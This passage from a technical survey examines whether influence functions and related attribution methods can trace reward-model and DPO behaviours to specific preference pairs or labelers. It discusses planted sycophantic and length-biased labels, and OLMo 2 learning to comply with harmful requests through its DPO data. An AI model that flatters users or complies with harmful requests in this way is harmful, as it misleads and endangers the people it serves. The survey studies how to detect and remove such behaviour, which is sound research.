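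The prediction assumes that dropping the pairs is a small change. Suppose a reward model with a single weight for length is fitted to 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer. One labeler judged 200 of them and always chose the longer answer. The other labelers chose it in half of the remaining 800. The longer answer therefore won 60% of the time, and the best length weight is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Without the biased labeler, the weight would be zero. The summed scores predict a drop of 0.33, which underestimates the labeler's effect by 18%.

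The error arises because the labeler's pairs supply part of the curvature, and the formula still includes that part after the pairs are removed. If a labeler supplies a share $s$ of the curvature in some direction, the correction multiplies the predicted shift in that direction by $1/(1-s)$. In the example $s$ is 0.2, and the corrected prediction is 0.42, much closer to the true value. For a labeler with 1% of the data, the correction is normally negligible. But if one person judged 80% of the pairs in which one response flatters the user, the uncorrected sum could be too small by a factor of about five in the direction the auditor is investigating.

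Influence estimates can also be wrong when labelers share a habit. Suppose a second person also chose the longer answer in all 200 of their comparisons, and the remaining 600 were evenly split. Dropping either person alone lowers the length weight by 0.34, but dropping both lowers it by 0.85, more than twice as much. The first-order estimates are 0.29 for one and 0.57 for both, because adding up scores ignores how the two people's pairs reinforce each other. Testing labelers one at a time would therefore underestimate a bias that many of them share.

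Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested on real data how well influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training examples. They trained logistic-regression models on five datasets, removed groups of up to 25% of the training examples, and retrained. The examples in each group had something in common, such as a shared feature value or a large influence on the same test case. The predicted effects were mostly smaller than the actual ones, sometimes much smaller, but the order of the groups was nearly the same, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which labeler matters most. However, Koh and colleagues also construct cases in which the agreement fails, and their models are convex, while a reward model built on a language model is not.

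One study comes closest to scoring real people. It computed the influence of each crowdworker who had contributed examples to MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. A crowdworker's influence didn't correlate with the number of examples they had contributed. In a second dataset, labeled by automatic rules, a rule's influence did grow with the number of examples it had labeled. The crowdworkers were not comparing responses, so the study shows that scoring individual people is feasible, but not that the scores would pick out a biased labeler in preference data.

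Summed scores would also need a baseline. If individual scores were pure noise, the typical total for a labeler with 400 pairs would be four times that for a labeler with 25, so the labelers with the most pairs would fill both ends of the ranking. Shuffling the labelers' names among the pairs many times and recomputing the totals would show how large a total arises by chance. Names should be shuffled only among pairs with the same type of prompt. In the HH survey, the annotators disagreed with 13% of the original labels in one random sample and 33% in the other, so a labeler who mostly judged pairs like those in the second sample could look worse than an equally careful colleague.

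### Two simulated labelers

Min and colleagues also tested whether they could use influence scores to teach a labeler to judge more like an expert. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. The responses come from HelpSteer2, where people had rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated labeler multiplies the four ratings by fixed weights, adds them up and prefers the response with the higher total. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she gives correctness the most weight and penalizes verbosity. Bob has five versions, one with weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. All five reward verbosity, which in effect gives him a length bias.

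Bob labels 8,218 pairs and Alice only 432. The experiment then runs as follows.

1. Train a reward model on Bob's pairs.
2. Compute the influence score of each of Bob's pairs, with Alice's pairs as the validation set.
3. Split Bob's pairs at the median score into a harmful half and a helpful half.
4. For each pair, subtract the loser's four ratings from the winner's.
5. Train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best dividing plane between two groups, to separate the halves by these four differences. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives Bob's new weights.

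If the winners tend to be more correct in helpful pairs and more verbose in harmful pairs, the new weights will favor correctness and penalize verbosity. The new weights raised Bob's agreement with Alice on the training pairs by 15.8%, from 73%. The cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45, from an average of about 0.36 across Bob's five original sets of weights to roughly 0.8. The same procedure with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor distances in place of influence scores made him worse. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough for the method to work reasonably well.

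The reward model improved much less. Its accuracy on Alice's pairs rose by 2.2%, or about ten of the 432 pairs if the figure is in percentage points.

The split at the median is crude, because it treats 4,109 pairs as probably mislabeled when Bob disagreed with Alice on only about 2,200. At least 46% of the flagged pairs therefore had labels that Alice would have given too. The classifier evidently works despite this, perhaps because the errors from wrongly flagged pairs don't all go in the same direction.

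A simpler method, fitting the weights directly to Alice's choices, might have done as well, since Bob can rate responses on the four criteria and Alice has already labeled 432 pairs. Min and colleagues rule it out by assuming that Bob has no ratings for Alice's pairs. In practice he could produce them, or someone could ask Alice what she values.

Min and colleagues list other limits. Both labelers see identical ratings and differ only in how they weigh them, whereas a real non-expert might misjudge correctness. A real labeler also wouldn't study the scores of thousands of pairs, but might read a few of the most and least helpful ones. They call for experiments with several labelers and with real people.

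### Real labelers

Adding up influence scores by labeler requires a record of who made each comparison. Neither Li and colleagues nor Min and colleagues mentions such a record in the HH data. Without one, they could not have traced the 47 mislabeled pairs, or any others, to particular labelers.

Some methods depend on data that link comparisons to individual annotators. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modeling (LoRe), which trains a small set of $K$ basic reward functions shared by all annotators. Each annotator $n$ has a list of weights $w_n$, and their reward is the weighted sum of the basic functions. With the basic functions fixed, adding an annotator requires only $K$ new weights. If one of the functions rewarded flattery, the weights would show which annotators favored it.

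The weights describe an annotator's taste, while influence measures how much their labels changed the model. An annotator who loves flattery but saw few flattering responses would have a large weight for it and hardly any effect on a reward model trained on everyone's pairs. An annotator with a mild taste for flattery and thousands of comparisons could bias the model more. An audit could use the weights to find annotators with the bias and the summed influence scores to find those whose labels changed the model.

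No published study appears to have computed influence scores for real labelers of preference data. The only evidence that the method can expose a labeler's sycophancy is indirect and comes from simulation. The planted labels imitate a sycophantic labeler, but they all follow one rule and aren't attributed to individual labelers. The simulated labelers Alice and Bob are distinct, but sycophancy isn't one of the four criteria on which they can differ.

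## Retraining tests of whether the scores predict what happens

An influence score estimates how the model would differ if particular preference pairs had counted for more or less in training. Rereading flagged pairs doesn't test this estimate, because it only shows whether their labels look wrong. The direct check is to change the data, retrain and see whether the model changes as the scores predict.

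Four research groups have run some version of this check on preference pairs, two with reward models and two with DPO. They removed, relabeled or isolated the pairs in one part of a ranking and tested whether the model got better or worse. They didn't compare the size of the change with the formula's prediction, so their results are evidence about the order of the scores, not their magnitude.

### Pruning a small reward model

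Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used TL;DR, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the better of two summaries of the same text. To save compute, they dropped every pair in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens, which left about 8,500 pairs. They also removed the original texts, so their reward model could score summaries only on features such as fluency, detail and length, not on accuracy.

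They trained the model for three epochs, scored the training pairs with conjugate gradients and removed the worst-scoring ones. Then they trained again from the original checkpoint with the same settings and measured accuracy on 1,000 test pairs. Accuracy was highest with the worst 10% removed, 1.5% higher than with all the data. With 15% removed, it was about the same as with all the data.

The gain isn't statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of around 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about three percentage points on either side. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would require roughly 17,000 test pairs, or fewer if the analysis compared the two models' answers on each pair. The 10% figure is also the best of several tried, and picking the best result tends to exaggerate a small effect.

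Removing the most helpful pairs had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to chance without the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked best, and to about 56% without the 30% that influence ranked best. Sampling error on 1,000 test pairs is unlikely to explain that six-point gap, but the intervals that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias plot cover only the choice of test pairs, not the differences between training runs.

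Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that helpful pairs lie in flat parts of the loss, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity and can safely be left out, while harmful pairs lie on steep slopes, where curvature matters. If so, the rankings with and without the inverse Hessian should agree on the best pairs. But in their own comparison, the two rankings agreed strongly on the worst pairs and hardly more than chance on the best ones.

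The two methods' agreement on the worst pairs also makes the 1.5% gain harder to believe. If both flag many of the same pairs, removing either list should have a similar effect. Yet at 10% removal, influence appeared to beat random removal, while gradient similarity did about as well as random.

The length of the training run may explain part of the pattern. Suppose gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ runs for $T$ steps, and one pair pushes steadily along a direction with curvature $h$. Per unit of push, the weights move by

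$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

After a long run this approaches the influence formula's factor of $1/h$. After a short run it is close to $\eta T$ regardless of curvature, as gradient similarity assumes. In the two-weight model from the introduction, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, many small steps with $\eta T = 1$ move the weights by 0.10 and 0.95 respectively. The pair that scored 9.9 with the inverse Hessian and 0 without it would score 0.85.

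Damping of 1 gave that pair a score of 0.8, so heavy damping can have a similar effect to a short run. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained for only about 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and used damping of 0.01, so their scores may describe a much longer run than the one they tested. This comparison is rough because their optimizer, AdamW, rescales each weight's steps. The possible mismatch in run length also doesn't explain why gradient similarity was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs.

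### Flipping flagged labels

In their planted-bias experiments, Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the pairs scored as most harmful and retrained the reward models. They report that accuracy rose significantly on the Concise and Less Sycophantic validation sets, even after a small number of flips.

They used those same sets to compute the scores. This is a reasonable test of the formula, because the score estimates the loss on exactly those pairs, but it is weak evidence that the reward model improved. A model that always prefers the shorter response would be right on every pair in the Concise set and wrong on every pair in the Verbose set. On the two sets together it would be right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

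Flipping any pair in which the preferred response is long teaches the model to prefer shorter responses, whether or not the original label was wrong. A fairer comparison would flip an equal number of such pairs chosen at random. If the influence scores identify the pairs that matter most, flipping those should raise accuracy on the Concise set faster than random flips do, and lower it less on the Verbose set. The sycophancy validation set has only 171 pairs, so one pair changes accuracy by 0.6 points and a small gain would be weak evidence.

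### When the most helpful pairs aren't the best training data

Zhang and colleagues tested their scores on the two small models they had trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. After each epoch, they split the training pairs into three equal groups by score and continued training from that checkpoint on one group at a time. They tracked the loss and the average margin on 300 other pairs.

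They call these scores "exact" influence to distinguish them from a faster substitute, but the scores are gradient similarities with the sign reversed. The low-scoring group is therefore the most harmful third, and the high-scoring group is the most helpful third.

Training on the most harmful third raised the test loss and pushed the average margin below zero. With the most helpful third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss and raised the margin. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with three overlapping groups, each containing 60% of the pairs.

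The average loss can rise along with the average margin because the sigmoid limits how much a large margin can lower the loss. Suppose ten test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47 per pair. If two of the margins grow to 10 and the other eight fall to −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.6, but the average loss also rises, to 0.78. The two large margins can lower the loss on their own pairs by at most 0.47 each, since the loss can't go below zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most helpful third made the model overfit to a narrow set of preferences.

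Their remedy is the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper threshold:

$$\text{keep } z \quad \text{if} \quad \delta_{\text{small}} < \text{score}(z) < \delta_{\text{large}}$$

They justify the upper limit by pointing out that preferences are subjective, so the validation gradient is an imperfect guide to what people want. Pairs that match it very closely may match its errors too.

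Early in these runs, training on the most helpful third of the data lowered the test loss and training on the most harmful third raised it, as the influence formula predicts. The formula's estimate holds for small changes near the current weights, and repeated training on a third of the data soon moves the weights outside that range. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far a score can be trusted than of whether its sign is right.

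Step size could also explain some of the pattern. A pair needs a large gradient to get an extreme score, so the two outer groups contain the pairs with the largest updates, while the middle group contains pairs with smaller ones, including pairs the model has already learned. Training on the most helpful third at a lower learning rate, or stopping when the test loss first rose, would show whether those pairs are poor data or just produce updates that are too large. Long responses may have larger gradients under DPO, so truncation might also remove many of the longest responses at both ends.

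Scoring pairs by gradients was too slow for the full dataset, so Zhang and colleagues built a substitute. It needs an auxiliary model, $\theta_{\text{val}}$, which they train on the validation set. The loss difference is how much better that model fits a training pair than the current model does:

$$\text{LossDiff}(z) = \ell(z;\theta) - \ell(z;\theta_{\text{val}}) \approx \eta\; g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

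The approximation holds if the auxiliary model is one gradient step away from the current one, but in practice the auxiliary model trains for a whole stage. On the smaller of the two models, the correlation with gradient similarity still reached 0.77. The final rule keeps a pair only if both its loss difference and its DPO margin fall in the middle of their ranges. The rule took five minutes on the 5,000 pairs, compared with about ten hours for computing the gradients.

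Zhang and colleagues used this rule to choose among 48,908 training pairs, then retrained from models that had not yet seen any preference pairs. A language model compared each retrained model with its starting model. For Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the 64% of pairs that the rule selected raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, from 78.4% to 87.1%. Keeping a random 64% gave 75.9%, and training on only the rejected pairs gave 61.2%.

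They retrained only Pythia-410M, the smallest model, to test truncated influence itself. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 86.2% with truncated influence, 85.2% with the faster rule, 76.6% with a random selection and 73.5% with all the data. These gains are far larger than the one Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found. But they come from removing both ends of the ranking, so they don't show that the pairs at the harmful end caused the difference. The win rate measures general quality and doesn't directly measure length bias or sycophancy.

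Zhang and colleagues also tested the rule with 10% to 40% of the validation labels flipped. Performance fell as the share of flipped labels rose, but in many cases it remained better than training on the full dataset. They suggest that pairs in the middle of the ranking are less sensitive to noisy validation labels. A simpler reason may be that the margin, which is half of the rule, doesn't use the validation set.

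### Useful pairs differ between models

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a pair can help one model and harm another. They found that the pairs selected for each of five models overlapped more within a family, such as the Pythia models, than between families. They also found that filtering by GPT-4's scores, which do not depend on the model being trained, sometimes did worse than using all the data. For Qwen3-8B with DPO, this filtering lowered the win rate on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, from 62.1% to 52.2%.

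The idea is plausible, since the error weight and the gradients both depend on the model, but the size of the effect is harder to judge. Two random selections that each keep 64% of the pairs overlap by 0.64 on average, because the measure divides the number of shared pairs by the size of the smaller selection. Selections for a single model would also differ between random seeds, and that difference would be the right baseline for comparing models. A result on 80 prompts is also noisy, with a standard error of about five points.

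In an audit, a list of harmful pairs from one reward model shouldn't be reused for another without checking, because the same mislabeled pair doesn't affect every model the same way.

### OLMo 2 and attribution by activations

OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that end in a formatting instruction, and Xiao and Aranguri tried to remove this behaviour in the largest of the tests. As a baseline, they retrained the model on the unmodified 378,341 pairs and sampled 100 responses to each of 120 such requests from real users. GPT-5-mini rated 7.63% of the responses harmful. A person who labelled 500 responses agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of them.

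Their own ranking method uses no gradients. It passes text through the checkpoint from before DPO and records the activations at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of the response. Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be that average. For a preference pair $z$ and for the behavior $b$, the method computes

$$v_z = \bar a(x,y_w) - \bar a(x,y_l), \qquad v_b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[\bar a(p_j, r_j^{\text{after}}) - \bar a(p_j, r_j^{\text{before}})\big]$$

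Here $p_j$ is a prompt that triggers the behavior, $r_j^{\text{after}}$ is the harmful response the model gives after DPO, and $r_j^{\text{before}}$ is the refusal it gave before. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between $v_z$ and $v_b$, so a high score means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in a similar way to how the harmful responses differ from the refusals.

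Xiao and Aranguri tested the direction $v_b$ separately by adding it to the activations of the pre-DPO model. When they scaled the vector by two, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one.

The method measures resemblance rather than influence. It doesn't use the error weight, and it averages over tokens so that responses don't dominate just because they are long. Retraining can test whether resemblance is a good enough substitute for influence.

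Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by activation similarity, by their DPO version of LESS, and by how much more toxic GPT-5-mini rated the chosen response than the rejected one. They then removed the top pairs in each ranking, or swapped their labels, and ran DPO again from the same starting checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each run. The baseline percentage was 7.63%.

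| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation similarity | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

All three rankings found pairs that contributed to the behavior. Removing the 3,000 pairs that LESS ranked highest, under 1% of the data, halved the behavior, while removing 3,000 random pairs barely changed it. This is the best evidence so far that a gradient score can trace an unplanned behavior to real preference pairs. Removing pairs didn't measurably hurt the model's mathematics or instruction following, although the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

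Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, about $300 with LESS and $500 with the toxicity judge. The first two figures leave out the search for the 150 prompts, which involved sampling about 3.2 million responses and which LESS also needs for its validation set. The judge does not need this search, and it did as well as LESS at 3,000 pairs and better at 30,000. The case for using gradients is weak when the behavior is easy to describe to a judge.

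### Where the OLMo 2 results depart from the formula

According to the influence formula, removing more pairs with harmful scores should keep reducing the behavior. With LESS, harmful responses fell to 3.10% after 12,000 removals but rose to 5.78% after 30,000. Either the scores of the next 18,000 pairs had the wrong sign on balance, or the effects of the pairs don't add up as the formula assumes. Xiao and Aranguri suggest, but don't test, that gradient scores measure local sensitivity and become noisy for pairs that have little in common with the behavior. Errors from random projection could have a similar effect, since they distort small scores more than large ones.

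The label swaps also didn't match the formula, which implies that swapping a pair's labels should have at least as much effect as removing the pair. With 3,000 pairs, swapping was less effective than removal for all three rankings. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of correctly labeled pairs is needed to overcome the noise in the rest, but this doesn't explain why correcting the labels would do less than removing the pairs. However, the formula predicts a change in loss, while the experiment measures how often the model writes harmful text, and these may not change together.

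Swapping 30,000 random labels, an important control, also lowered harmful responses, to 4.96%, perhaps because noisier labels weaken the effect of DPO in general. It also reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68.5%. The main result for activation similarity is a 78% reduction in harmful responses, from 7.63% to 1.66%, but the reduction is 67% when compared with the random swaps.

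Xiao and Aranguri report intervals of 0.2 to 0.5 points around each result, but they computed them by resampling the prompts, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. The baseline and the random removals give an idea of that variation. Their results were 6.67%, 6.78%, 7.63% and 8.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If other runs vary as much, a gap of less than about two points between two runs could easily be chance.

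By that standard, LESS's advantage over activation similarity at 3,000 pairs (3.75% against 5.13%) could be due to chance, as could the difference between removing LESS's top 30,000 pairs and removing 30,000 at random. The advantage of activation similarity at 30,000 pairs (2.86% against 5.78%) is probably real. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, which may be smaller when the behavior is rarer.

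### One labeler and twenty writers

GPT-4o labeled OLMo 2's preference data. For each prompt, the developers collected responses from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. In the pairs behind the harmful behavior, GPT-4o probably gave a response credit for doing what the user asked, even when refusing would have been better.

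The dataset had only one labeler, so Xiao and Aranguri compared the models that had written the responses instead. They calculated what share of each model's winning responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. With activation similarity, InternLM-2.5-20B had the highest share, 1.87%, compared with 0.79% for the dataset as a whole. They then removed every pair that included a response from any of the four models with the highest shares and trained again.

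The rate of harmful responses fell to 2.33% with the four models from activation similarity and to 3.28% with the four from LESS. The lowest rate, 1.17%, came from a variant of activation similarity that takes the highest similarity to any one of the 150 examples. The intervention is crude because the four models from activation similarity wrote the winning responses in 99,004 pairs, or 26% of the data, and more than 98% of those pairs weren't in the top 3,000.

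Each ranking picked a different set of four models, yet each removal cut the behavior by more than half. Perhaps many of the models contributed to it, or perhaps removing any four would have helped because it removes a lot of data. Removing four models at random would settle the question, but Xiao and Aranguri don't report doing so. Anyone who sums influence scores by human labeler and drops the worst labelers would need the same control.

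### The verbosity cluster

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for behaviors they hadn't specified in advance. They took random prompts from a collection of real conversations, computed the difference in activations between the responses before and after DPO, and compared each difference with the vectors of random training pairs. Clustering these similarities grouped prompts and training pairs with similar changes.

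In one cluster, the model had learned to give longer replies to short greetings, and the matching training pairs rewarded padding. In one pair, the prompt asked whether the assistant spoke Spanish. Both responses said yes and offered help, but the chosen one went on for several more sentences. A test of this cluster sampled five replies to each of 16 greetings from both checkpoints. The average reply grew from about 20 tokens to about 34.

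This is the closest any of these studies comes to tracing length bias to real DPO pairs, but Xiao and Aranguri didn't remove the pairs in the cluster and train again. Each test needs a full DPO run, and they used theirs on the harmful behavior. Similarity is therefore the only evidence linking those pairs to the longer greetings. Another cluster linked DPO to about six times as much bold text as before, and it has no retraining test either.

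A person has to read the clusters and decide what the members of each have in common, although similar clusters appeared when Xiao and Aranguri repeated the clustering on other random samples. In the web version of their work, they write that they don't claim the method alone would have identified the harmful behavior, which they first noticed through the unusual format of certain prompts in the conversation data.

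### Random variation and what a score should predict

Training a model twice on the same data gives two different models, because batch order and other random choices change. So if a single model retrained in a leave-one-out test differs from the original, the missing preference pair may not be the cause.

In the OLMo 2 results, removing the top 3,000 pairs in the LESS ranking lowered harmful responses by 3.9 points, or about 0.0013 points per pair. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points, so reliably detecting the average effect of one pair would take nearly five million training runs with the pair and as many without it. Detecting a group effect of one point would take about eight runs of each kind, and detecting an effect of two points would take about two of each.

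One reply to studies that find influence functions unreliable is that they compare the scores with the wrong thing. Under distributional training data attribution, the target is the change in the distribution of outcomes over many training runs, and in the simplest case the change in their average. If $s$ stands for the random choices and $f$ for the behavior of interest, that change is

$$\Delta f = \mathbb{E}_s\big[f(\theta(D \setminus S,\, s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[f(\theta(D,\, s))\big]$$

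where $D$ is the training data and $S$ the removed pairs. A score could predict this average well and still fail to match any single retrained model. The argument is sound, and it affects how to read every experiment in this section, since most of the comparisons appear to rest on one run per condition.

Chance differences between runs don't explain every failure, since the reversal in the LESS results at 30,000 removals is larger than the variation between the random runs. Developers also usually deploy one model from one run, and its odd behaviours may be partly due to chance. An average over runs can't show which pairs caused a behaviour that appears in only one of them.

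### Studies of influence functions on language models

Most of the dispute over reliability concerns models trained on ordinary text. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) examines several tasks and finds that a number of factors severely limit the use of influence functions. It calls for other definitions of influence and other ways to find influential examples. The study doesn't settle whether influence functions work for preference pairs, because it covers other kinds of training data.

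*Under the Influence* is more favorable. It trains GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and tests gradient similarity, K-FAC and a method called TrackStar on them. It compares the methods' rankings with the results of retraining on controlled splits of the data, in one setting about grammar and another about facts. On average the influential examples mattered, but they didn't always have the property under study, and how often they did varied by setting.

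That finding applies to audits of preference data. In the four-pair example, pair A increased the model's preference for longer responses although the two responses in that pair were equally long. Someone checking such a pair for length bias would call it a false alarm, but a retraining test might confirm the score. Conversely, an annotator may agree that a flagged label is wrong, but removing the pair may change nothing because hundreds of similar pairs remain.

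*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes its estimate as an infinitesimal version of asking what would happen if a sequence were added to the training set. An experiment that removes 8% of the data makes a much larger change. If the scores fail to predict the result, the infinitesimal estimate may still be right, but anyone who wants to clean a dataset needs to know the effect of the larger change.

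Benchmarks could make such comparisons more systematic. Cathy Jiao and colleagues published one, DATE-LM, in 2025 to evaluate attribution methods for language models. In the web version of their work, Xiao and Aranguri object that existing benchmarks rely on deliberately poisoned data, which may be easier to find than the errors that arise in ordinary data collection. They offer the OLMo 2 behavior as a more natural test, but nobody has a list of the pairs truly responsible for it, so testing each new method requires new DPO runs. No general attribution benchmark appears to include a preference loss.

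The retraining evidence on pairwise losses therefore comes from the four groups discussed above. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used the Bradley–Terry loss and included an estimate of curvature, as did Min and colleagues. The other two groups, Zhang and colleagues and Xiao and Aranguri, used DPO with scores based on gradient similarity or activations. Zhang and colleagues also tested the hinge loss of SLiC. No published study appears to have retrained a DPO model to test a score that uses an inverse Hessian.

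A stronger test would be practical for a small reward model. An experimenter could train it on 100 random halves of the data, with five seeds for each, and average the validation loss over the seeds. The formula predicts the loss for each half from the summed scores of the missing pairs, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses would test the whole ranking at once. Researchers have run a test of this kind on reinforcement-learning rollouts. A model like that of Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trains in about 200 steps, so 500 runs on half the data would take fewer than 100,000 steps in all.
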